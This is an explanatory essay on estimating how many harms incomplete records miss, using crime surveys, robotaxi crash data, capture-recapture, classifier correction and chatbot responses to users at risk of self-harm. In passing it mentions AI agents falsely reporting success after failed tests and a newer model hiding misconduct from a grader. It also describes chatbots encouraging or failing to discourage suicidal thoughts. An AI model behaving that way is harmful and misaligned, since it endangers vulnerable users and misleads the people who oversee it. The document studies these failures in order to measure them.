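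Between 2023 and 2024, the share of robberies that reached the police rose from 42% to 73%, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. Both changes were statistically significant, but it's hard to believe that victims' behaviour changed that much. The 2024 figures come from only half the usual sample, because the other half was answering a new questionnaire, and robbery and rape are rare enough that a small number of interviews can shift the result. If the police recorded 100,000 robberies in each year, an analyst would estimate 236,000 robberies using the 2023 share and 136,000 using the 2024 share.

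*Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) puts violent crime in 2024 at 28.7 per 1,000 people on the new questionnaire, compared with 23.3 on the old one. Property crime was 138.0 per 1,000 households instead of 97.6, although about a quarter of that gap comes from vandalism, which the old total left out. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the gap was generally larger for crimes that more often go unreported. For example, the rate of rape and sexual assault was 3.2 per 1,000 people on the new questionnaire and 2.0 on the old one, while robbery was 2.2 on both. Car theft is an exception, since its rate was about 40% higher on the new questionnaire even though victims report most car thefts.

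A redesign in the 1990s had a similar effect. According to figures from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which is responsible for the survey, the new questions raised the estimated rate of violent crime reported to the police 1.3-fold and that of unreported violent crime 1.8-fold. The estimated share reported to the police therefore fell from about 50% to 43%.

The household survey and police records agree more closely on trends in crime than on levels. In 2025, violent crime fell by about 10% in the survey and 9.3% in police records, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Property crime fell by 19% in the survey and 12.4% in police records. Part of that difference may arise because police records include thefts from shops and other businesses, which a household survey misses. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, advise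 using both sources to judge changes in crime.

The survey can't correct every police figure. It can't interview murder victims, and some people won't tell an interviewer about an assault they didn't report to the police. In 2025, 53% of eligible households took part, and 78% of eligible people in those households gave an interview, so about four in ten of the intended respondents were interviewed. Statisticians can reweight the answers to match the population by age or sex, but they can't be sure that people who declined had suffered the same amount of crime as those who took part.

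### Comparing driverless cars with people

Police records also miss many road crashes. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger cite a federal estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) quotes an earlier federal estimate that 60% of crashes that only damaged property went unreported. Such estimates rely heavily on asking drivers about crashes they didn't report. Insurance claims provide another check, though they leave out damage that drivers pay for themselves.

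Crash records for driverless cars are more complete than those for human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any physical contact involving their automated cars. A scrape at walking pace could therefore count as a crash for a robotaxi, although most human drivers would not have reported it to anyone.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) corrected for this by reading the companies' descriptions of the crashes. They reduced 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. Their answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

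Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive puts the rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, so Waymo's rate is 68% lower.

Whether Waymo's driverless cars look better or worse than human drivers depends on the correction. About 18% of crashes in cars without a remote operator counted as reportable, which suggests that Waymo's driverless cars had roughly 350 crashes in all, or seven per million miles. Comparing that rate with the police figure for human drivers would have made the cars look about 70% worse.

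To change the conclusion, the researchers would have had to judge about 203 crashes reportable instead of 64. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written version of the same test, and the model judged 26.8% of crashes reportable, compared with the IIHS team's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 61% lower than the human rate.

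But companies write these accounts themselves and often leave out relevant facts. Jang found 512 crashes where the company had named a police agency in a separate field of the form. The model classed 240 of them as not reportable, and the written account for 237 of those didn't mention the police. Jang therefore treats the share of crashes the model classed as reportable as a minimum.

A mechanical rule can be worse than a judgement. One such rule counts a crash as serious if a vehicle needed towing, but companies tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. With all tows included, backing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious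 backing crashes remained.

The human figures also vary by state. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying comparisons based on police reports, partly because California's records systematically omit property-damage crashes, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. According to Collision Repair Mag, IIHS found a gap of 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. The missing crashes could help explain that difference, but not all of it, because the gap was 71% in Los Angeles, which is also in California.

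Counting only severe crashes avoids most of the correction for under-reporting, because severe crashes are harder to leave unreported. Waymo says that, up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figures imply about three such crashes instead of 58, and three are too few to conclude much about any one city or type of crash.

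Insurance claims are another alternative. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo does better than human drivers by all these methods, but the methods measure different events, so their percentages aren't estimates of the same quantity.

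### The smallest earthquake a network can reliably detect

Seismologists work out the magnitude above which their instruments detect almost every earthquake, called the magnitude of completeness. For most purposes, they then ignore smaller earthquakes rather than try to estimate how many are missing from their records.

They can find this threshold because earthquake sizes follow a regular pattern, known as the Gutenberg–Richter law:

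log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or above, *a* reflects how active the region is, and *b* is usually close to 1. If *b* is 1, lowering *M* by 1 multiplies *N* by ten. Suppose a catalogue has 10 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above, 100 of at least 4, 1,000 of at least 3, but only 4,000 of at least 2, where the law predicts 10,000. The catalogue is probably complete down to about magnitude 3, but has only 3,000 of the expected 9,000 earthquakes between magnitudes 2 and 3.

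This reasoning assumes that the pattern continues below the threshold, so a check that doesn't depend on the law is useful. In *Searching for hidden earthquakes in Southern California* (2019), Ross, Trugman and colleagues searched a decade of existing recordings for faint signals that resembled those of known earthquakes. They found 1.81 million earthquakes, about ten times as many as in the standard catalogue.

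The threshold falls when engineers add instruments, and it rises for hours after a large earthquake because overlapping shaking from many aftershocks hides the small ones. An analyst who ignored this would wrongly conclude that large earthquakes temporarily suppress small ones. Drug reports are distorted in the opposite direction, because attention to one event leads people to report more of the others.

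Extrapolating below the threshold is risky even when the pattern holds. Going from magnitude 4 down to magnitude 1 multiplies the count by 1,000 if *b* is 1, but by only about 250 if *b* is 0.8.

### Why a multiplier doesn't travel

Each calibration can be turned into a multiplier, the number by which an analyst would have to multiply the record to match the benchmark. These pairs come from the studies above:

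| Record | One multiplier | Another multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect reports in general practice | 20 for all reactions | 5 for serious ones |
| Reports of severe skin reactions | 25 in Canada | 1.4 at an Australian centre |
| Hospital discharge codes | 18 for harm that prolonged the stay | 1 for deaths |
| Police reports of theft, 2024 | 1.3 for cars | 3.9 for most other property |
| Police reports of robbery | 2.4 in 2023 | 1.4 in 2024 |
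| Police reports of crashes | 2.5 for property damage only | 1.5 for injuries |

Some of these differences are partly noise, particularly for robbery and for the hospital deaths. Others have plain causes, such as insurance for stolen cars, that won't be the same for another harm or in another country. A multiplier can also go out of date. If the true rate of side effects in Ghana didn't change, a multiplier that was right in 2012 would have been almost ten times too high by 2018.

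Even within one country and year, an average multiplier gives wrong estimates if the mix of harms differs from the mix used to calculate it. American victims reported 30.5% of all property crimes in 2024, which gives a multiplier of 3.3. If a town's police recorded 900 car thefts and 100 other thefts, that multiplier would give an estimate of about 3,300 thefts, but correcting each type separately would give about 1,600. A company would make the same error if it found that one chatbot failure in 20 led to a complaint and applied that rate to a coding agent. People probably complain far more readily about an agent deleting a folder than about a chatbot getting a date wrong.

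### What it would take to calibrate AI records

A chart review for AI would need access to logs. Reviewers would draw conversations at random, including those from business customers, and search them for triggers such as a user correcting the model or an agent reporting success after a failed test. A second reviewer would decide whether the model had failed. The reviewers would also have to read some conversations without triggers. Suppose they sample 20,000 conversations and confirm 100 failures, all in conversations with triggers. If they read 1,000 of the conversations without triggers and find no failures, the failure rate among all the conversations without triggers could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean nearly 60 missed failures.

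*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in a monitored group. An AI company could likewise compare complaints per 100,000 conversations with confirmed failures per 100,000 sampled conversations, without matching individual users. It would need to check the complaints too, because some would concern things that weren't failures, as most of the malpractice claims in the Harvard study did.

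A survey wouldn't need the company's cooperation. Interviewers could ask a random sample of the public about specific experiences in the past six months, such as losing an account or finding a fake image of themselves, and whether they had told anyone. The crime surveys suggest that specific prompts matter a great deal. The sample would also need to be large. If one person in 1,000 suffers a given harm in that period, a survey of 10,000 people would find about ten victims, and the true number could easily be half or nearly twice that. If 0.5% of the others wrongly blamed AI for something, they would add about 50 false cases. Surveys also can't count harms that people never noticed, such as a rejection by hiring software.

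A completeness threshold would require a class of failure so serious that nearly every case enters some record. Teoh and colleagues relied on this idea when they found no fatal crashes in the federal reports. They assumed that none had gone unreported because the press would have covered them, which is a reasonable assumption for robotaxis.

Even severe harm can go unreported, though, as it did when hospital staff reported none of the four deaths. For the records to show an AI failure, someone also has to connect the harm with AI. If a patient dies after software suggests the wrong dose, the hospital may record the death without mentioning the software.

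Estimating milder AI failures from severe ones would be even harder, because nobody has established that their sizes follow a law like the one for earthquakes. Suppose a complete record contained 100 failures that each cost at least $1 million, including 10 that cost at least $10 million. If the count kept growing tenfold each time the cost threshold fell tenfold, there would be 100,000 failures costing at least $1,000. But with only ten cases in the top group, the real ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18, so the estimate could range from roughly 20,000 to 600,000.

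## How can incomplete records be turned into an estimate?

For most AI failures, there is no better measurement to calibrate the record against. Statisticians can still estimate what a record misses, for example by comparing two incomplete lists or correcting for a classifier's known errors. These methods use an assumption in place of the missing measurement, and a wrong assumption can change the estimate severalfold.

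### Two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture began as a way to count wild animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. The same reasoning works for lists of incidents:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

In an invented example, one archive has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 16 appear in both. The first archive contains a fifth of the incidents in the second, so it probably contains about a fifth of all incidents, which puts the total at about 600. The archives hold 184 different incidents between them, so about 416 are missing from both. Because there are only 16 matches, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 410 to 860, and it accounts only for chance.

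*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula. The set of incidents must stay the same while both lists are compiled. Every incident must have the same chance of entering a given list. Being on one list must not affect an incident's chance of being on the other. The analyst must match incidents across the lists without errors.

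Suppose instead that being on one list triples the odds of being on the other. The number missing from both lists is then three times as large, at 1,248, and the total is 1,432. If being on one list cut the odds to a third, the total would be about 320. The counts of 120, 80 and 16 fit all three totals equally well, because the totals differ only in the number of unseen incidents.

The formula probably gives too low a total for AI archives, because they copy the same viral stories. In another invented case, both archives include 20 viral incidents out of 1,000, and each has an independent 10% chance of including any of the other 980. Each archive will have about 118 incidents and they will share about 30, so the formula gives roughly 470, less than half the true number. An analyst who could identify the viral incidents could set them aside, apply the formula to the rest and get close to 1,000.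 *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) warns of the same bias in counts of migrant deaths, where news outlets may repeat other sources and make the records look more complete than they are.

Matching errors can push the estimate either way. Missing four of the 16 matches would raise it from 600 to 800, while adding four false matches would lower it to 480. AI incidents are hard to match because archives divide them differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, uses one record for a malware campaign, however many victims it had. An archive with one entry per victim would have no obvious match for that record.

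A third list lets the analyst measure whether any two lists tend to include the same incidents. But three lists produce only seven observable combinations, such as "on A and B but not C", and a full model has eight unknowns, so the analyst must still assume something about the incidents on no list. The usual assumption is that the three lists have no interaction beyond the pairwise ones.

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The closest precedent may be *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, which matched a news-based list of people killed by American police in 2015 with official death records. Both AI archives described earlier rely mainly on news, so an analyst would need a second list from another kind of source, such as court filings or insurance claims.

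The method can also estimate what human reviewers miss. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently read 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15, the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. The formula gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 they found between them. This estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers would tend to overlook the same subtle defects.

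### The dispute over war deaths

Researchers have argued most fiercely over using capture-recapture to count people killed in wars. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used it for the 1980–2000 conflict between the state and the Shining Path guerrillas. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), the data contained 24,692 identified victims, and the commission estimated a total of about 69,000.

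The lists overlapped very little for people killed by the Shining Path. The commission had documented most of them, while the public defender's office had documented fewer than 70 and other human rights groups fewer than 400, according to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021). The commission's statisticians therefore estimated the combined number of people killed by the state and the Shining Path, then subtracted a separate estimate of the state's victims.

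The economist Silvio Rendon objected to this subtraction in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012). In 2019 he applied the method directly in the areas where the lists overlapped enough and extrapolated to the others. He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total and attributed 18,341 to the Shining Path, compared with the commission's 31,331. He also attributed most of the killings to the state, reversing one of the commission's best-known findings.

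Two of the original statisticians replied that Rendon's figure was impossible because an estimate of all killings can't be lower than the number already documented. *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), from the human rights statistics group HRDAG, adds a later government survey to the commission's data and counts 19,636 documented killings by the Shining Path, after using a model to fill in missing perpetrators. The two statisticians also accused Rendon of extrapolating from unrepresentative areas.

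Rendon answered that the merged data were provisional and that his critics should have compared them with his whole confidence interval. He also found that the subtraction method predicted negative numbers of killings in 26 of 58 areas and met the commission's own statistical standards in only one. He called on the statisticians to retract their estimates.

Rendon's estimate is probably too low. The documented count of 19,636 falls inside his interval of 15,637 to 21,045, but even the top of that interval allows only about 1,400 undocumented killings. That is hard to believe when only 4,340 of the documented killings appeared in both the survey and the earlier data. The subtraction is also unreliable, because it predicts negative deaths in nearly half the areas. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019), a reanalysis by members of the original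 team, used more data and a different model. One set of its estimates attributed 34,267 killings to the Shining Path and 22,331 to the state, while another attributed 29,391 to the state.

The war in Gaza has revived the argument over capture-recapture estimates. A 2025 study used the method to estimate 64,260 deaths from injuries up to the end of June 2024. In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) point out that two of the study's three lists came from the health ministry, and that plausible models of the same data produced intervals ranging from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Dulce Rubio and her co-authors later estimated 59,441 deaths by treating missing details about the victims differently.

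Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households and estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to early January 2025. The ministry's count was 34.7% below their estimate, close to the 39.1% gap that the capture-recapture study found for its shorter period. That agreement is the best evidence here for the capture-recapture method, but it depends on the survey being accurate. Ynetnews' *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* reports criticism that interviewers mostly visited homes along main roads and that several teams seem to have covered the same area.

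### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

Capture-recapture deals with failures that never reach a list. If a company can search its own logs, it has the opposite problem of too many records to read, and it usually relies on a classifier to flag the failures. The share it flags includes false alarms and leaves out the failures it misses:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

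Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it correctly leaves alone. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of conversations and has 80% sensitivity. These invented figures give very different results depending on its specificity:

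| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 97% | −1.3% |

At 98% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A negative estimate means at least one input is wrong or distorted by chance. Sensitivity matters much less here. At 99% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

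The company would have to measure specificity very precisely. If reviewers read 1,000 clean conversations and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged 10, the false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.9%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction when one language model grades another, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to models that recommend products and films, and sometimes recommend items that aren't in the catalogue. For Amazon products, the corrected rates of invented items were 44.4% to 65.4%. For films, the researchers had only three hand-labelled invented titles to estimate one kind of error, and three of the four corrected rates were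 negative. They kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

The formula is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. This condition would fail if a newer model was better at hiding its misconduct.

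When a classifier flags nothing, the correction formula can't give a failure rate above zero, whatever the classifier's sensitivity. The coffee-ordering agent's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger batch, the language model that graded the conversations wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220, but the developers had never connected its grades to the check.

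When failures are rare, it can help to narrow the search before applying the correction. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to find cases of harm during pregnancy in police accounts of car crashes. At a rate of about one in a thousand, even a small false-alarm rate would produce more false cases than real ones, so the researchers applied the correction only to a group of accounts where such cases seemed roughly a thousand times as common. Cases outside that group would need a separate check.

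### When a check finds no failures

A sample with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent checks all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still 5% is approximately

upper bound = 3 / *n*

An analyst who finds no failures in 1,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports this kind of upper limit for its evaluation method. The method raised no false alarms in 20 test cases, which gives an exact upper limit of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate. The paper notes that this limit doesn't cover kinds of cases it hadn't sampled.

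The bound applies only to failures that the check can detect. If a grader catches 40% of failures, the bound from 1,000 conversations rises from 0.3% to 0.75%. For the coffee agent, no flags in 100 conversations would suggest a failure rate below about 3%, despite the 23 defects. The check detected only crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, so the bound didn't cover failures such as ignoring a customer's allergy.

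The checks must also be independent. A thousand prompts that reword the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten prompts. Even with independent checks, bounding a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million clean results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that if a harm is rare enough, finding no failures in a test up to a given size is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

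If the sample does contain failures, the ones that appear only once help to estimate how much remains undiscovered:

share of future failures of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all failures in the sample

The share of recorded failures that are the only example of their kind estimates the share of future failures that will be of a kind nobody has seen. In an invented sample of 200 failures, 12 are the only example of their kind, so the estimate is about 6%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) tested this rule on simulated software bugs. With 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29% and the true share 28%. The rule won't work on an ordinary bug tracker, which records that someone filed a bug but not how many users encountered it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies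 the same quantity for AI and notes that a faulty grader distorts it, because failures the grader never recognises don't get added to the list of known kinds.

### Reports that haven't arrived yet

Late reports make recent months look too safe. If past delays are a good guide, the correction is simple:

corrected count = reports so far / share of reports expected by now

Suppose 60% of reports usually arrive within a month. Twelve reports about last month's incidents would then imply 20 in the end.

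Abraham and colleagues applied this correction to the AI Incident Database. They fitted a delay curve to driverless-car incidents and estimated that about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days, 74% within 90 and 82% within 180. They corrected the last six months of the driverless-car series and the last four months of the deepfake series, where the median delay since 2021 was one day. They chose six months for driverless cars because 95% of the delays they had observed were shorter than that. But under the fitted curve, 18% of reports still haven't arrived after six months. A count from six months ago would therefore need to be raised by about 5% based on the observed delays, or 22% based on the curve.

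The observed delays are probably too short, since an incident that will take three years to surface isn't in the data yet. The delay correction also works by division, so a month with no reports stays at zero, and most months in the driverless-car series had none. Even a perfect correction adds only the incidents that will eventually be reported. Delays can also change. If a database's operators hire more editors and clear the backlog, an analyst who uses the old delays will overcorrect and see a surge that didn't happen.

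### Checking a random sample

A random audit needs fewer assumptions than the other methods, but the auditor must have access to the full record. If failures are rare, a simple random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time on clean cases. Auditors can instead check suspicious cases more often, as long as they know each case's chance of selection and weight it accordingly:

estimated failures = sum, over the failures found, of 1 / (chance that the auditor checked that case)

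In an invented log of 100,000 conversations, software marks 2,000 as risky. Reviewers read 500 of the risky conversations (one in 4) and find 150 failures. They also read 1,000 of the other 98,000 (one in 98) and find 2. Each failure found in the first group represents an estimated 4 in the log, and each in the second represents 98, so the estimate is 150 × 4 + 2 × 98 = 796 failures, or about 0.8% of conversations. Without these weights, the estimate would be 152 failures in 1,500 conversations, or about 10%.

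The two failures in the low-risk group add the most uncertainty to the estimate, because they could represent from about 25 to 700 failures in the log.

Pinterest has run a sampling system every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which favours posts with many views or high risk scores but gives every post some chance of selection. Violations are 6 to 11 times as common in the resulting sample as in one selected by views alone. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of its work.

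Dobi and colleagues found that the measured rate of violations on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so estimates of failures based on complaints may be unreliable. They also check any sudden rise for false alarms before trusting it. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't see how common violations are.

Anyone without access to a company's logs usually has to combine several rough guesses instead.

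### Multiplying uncertain guesses

In the chatbot example from the start, an archive held 50 records. Users noticed 20% of failures and reported 5% of those, and the archive kept half of the reports, which implied 10,000 failures. In practice those three percentages would be guesses. Suppose the analyst thinks the share noticed could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the share reported by a factor of 3, and the share kept by a factor of 1.5.

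Multiplying the extremes would give a factor of 9, or between about 1,100 and 90,000 failures. That range is too wide if the guesses are independent, because all three are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction. Simulation gives a fairer one. Mengesha and colleagues draw a random value for each uncertain quantity with the formula

value = best guess × e^(σ*Z*), where σ = ln(uncertainty factor) / 1.96

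*Z* is a random number from a standard bell curve. With this choice of σ, 95% of the draws fall within the stated factor of the best guess. The analyst calculates the result from one set of draws, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. Here the range is about 2,600 to 39,000 failures, a factor of 3.9 either way.

The method can include other information. Mengesha and colleagues exclude any draw with fewer failures than the number already documented. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 10,000 rounds of resampling to carry uncertainty through the classifier correction. In each round, the researchers drew a new sample of papers and new values for the classifier's sensitivity, which they had measured as 61 in 70, and its specificity, measured as 91 in 94.

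A simulation doesn't improve the guesses and can make them look more precise than they are. If one misjudgement, such as overestimating how attentive users are, affects all three percentages, the errors no longer offset each other and the range widens towards the factor of 9. The range also depends on uncertainty factors that the analyst chose, and Mengesha and colleagues offer no formal way to set them.

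Under this method, the analyst gives no estimate if the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. The chatbot example is within that limit, since its upper limit is about 15 times its lower one. If the analyst also had to guess a fourth quantity that could be wrong by a factor of 10, the upper limit would be about 210 times the lower one, and there would be no estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify several real harms, including deepfake investment scams. For these, they started with American complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud linked to AI-generated media, which rose from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer group, which would imply roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. But the surveys are old, nobody knows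 how many of the complaints involved deepfakes, and there is no count of attempted scams to divide by.

Wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match were even harder to estimate. There are only a few documented American cases a year. Seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody keeps a full count of theirs. The documented cases set a minimum for the number of wrongful arrests, but the researchers found no basis for an estimate above it.

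## Can a rate be built from public figures? Chatbots and conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly to American users who were thinking about suicide or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, but that any one conversation became much less likely to go badly. The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The improvement per conversation is more believable, although it depends on a guess about how ChatGPT behaved in 2024.

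### A question in four parts

They first define exactly what to count, using a template called SORT, which is named after its four parts. It borrows from a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions.

| Part | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
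| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year (2024, then 2025) |

The harm in this question is a bad response from the chatbot, whether or not the user was later hurt. A question about suicide deaths among teenagers would be closer to what most people worry about, but very few recorded incidents would fit it.

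They then grade the evidence for each quantity:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources and proxies.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, because the experts can't agree or the range is too wide.

The weakest input determines the grade of the result. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues had first-grade evidence of harm from federal reports, which listed 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. But they had to piece together the number of miles driven, so they expressed only medium confidence in the crash rate. For the self-harm question, the evidence for both quantities is second-grade.

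### Two databases and 33 lawsuits

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, and three were safety tests that drew out bad responses. The other three were composite reports, each covering many people or chatbots. Two of these raised the harm count from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

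One of those two was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. That figure counts people in distress, so it doesn't belong in a minimum for bad responses. Mengesha and colleagues also say that the database counts point in the same direction as their main estimate, but the main estimate relies on OpenAI's figures too. Their search procedure abstains when either year has fewer than three matches, so it shouldn't have produced a trend from the database.

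The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite reports by hand, one suicide remained for 2024, and three cases remained for 2025, with four people harmed.

Lawsuits are a little more numerous. By December 2026, a suit over the death of a 15-year-old was one of 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and they arrive in batches. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 new complaints in two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general who share the same lawyers, and those complaints have large passages in common. The 13 complaints also cover other harms, including delusions, poor tax advice and the collection of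 children's data. Four of the private suits came from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen, so the number of suits depends partly on how many cases one organisation can take on.

Dividing 33 lawsuits by millions of bad responses would not give a useful recording probability, because people sue over an injury and most bad responses probably don't lead to one.

### Building the estimate

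Since the databases were so thin, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied published figures together:

bad conversations per week = US weekly users × share with a relevant conversation × share of responses that are bad

ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024. About 18% of its users are American, which gives 25 million. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so the researchers scaled this up to 34 million American users of all chatbots. The same steps give 243 million for December 2025, when ChatGPT had about 850 million users and a smaller share of the traffic. They estimated the months in between by linear interpolation.

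The second input is the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every week and every chatbot gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

For the third input, the researchers used OpenAI's test results for successive ChatGPT models. They assumed that 60% of responses were bad from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5. Multiplying the inputs for each month and adding up the results gives 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

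| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The paper gives the last figure as 0.55, presumably from unrounded totals, but prints the calculation as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3. The printed version equals about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had got worse.

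The yearly totals don't show the sharp fall in the second half of 2025. On these inputs, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025, and 29,000 in December 2025. Total harm rose from 2024 to 2025, but the weekly total ended slightly below where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

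### The share of bad responses

The third input is the weakest because it comes from deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimate treats them as representative, so its totals are probably too high.

The percentages also depend on the test. In the main test, the share of responses that fell short dropped from 23% for the August model to 9% for the October one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two more tests of the same models. Unsafe responses fell from 12.6% to 6.7% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 19.5% to 11% when they asked for instructions. The levels differ by up to a factor of two, but the share fell by between 44% and 61% in every test. OpenAI also estimates that responses falling short of its standard became 65% less common in real use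 as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. The improvement in late 2025 therefore looks real, at least for ChatGPT and by OpenAI's own grading.

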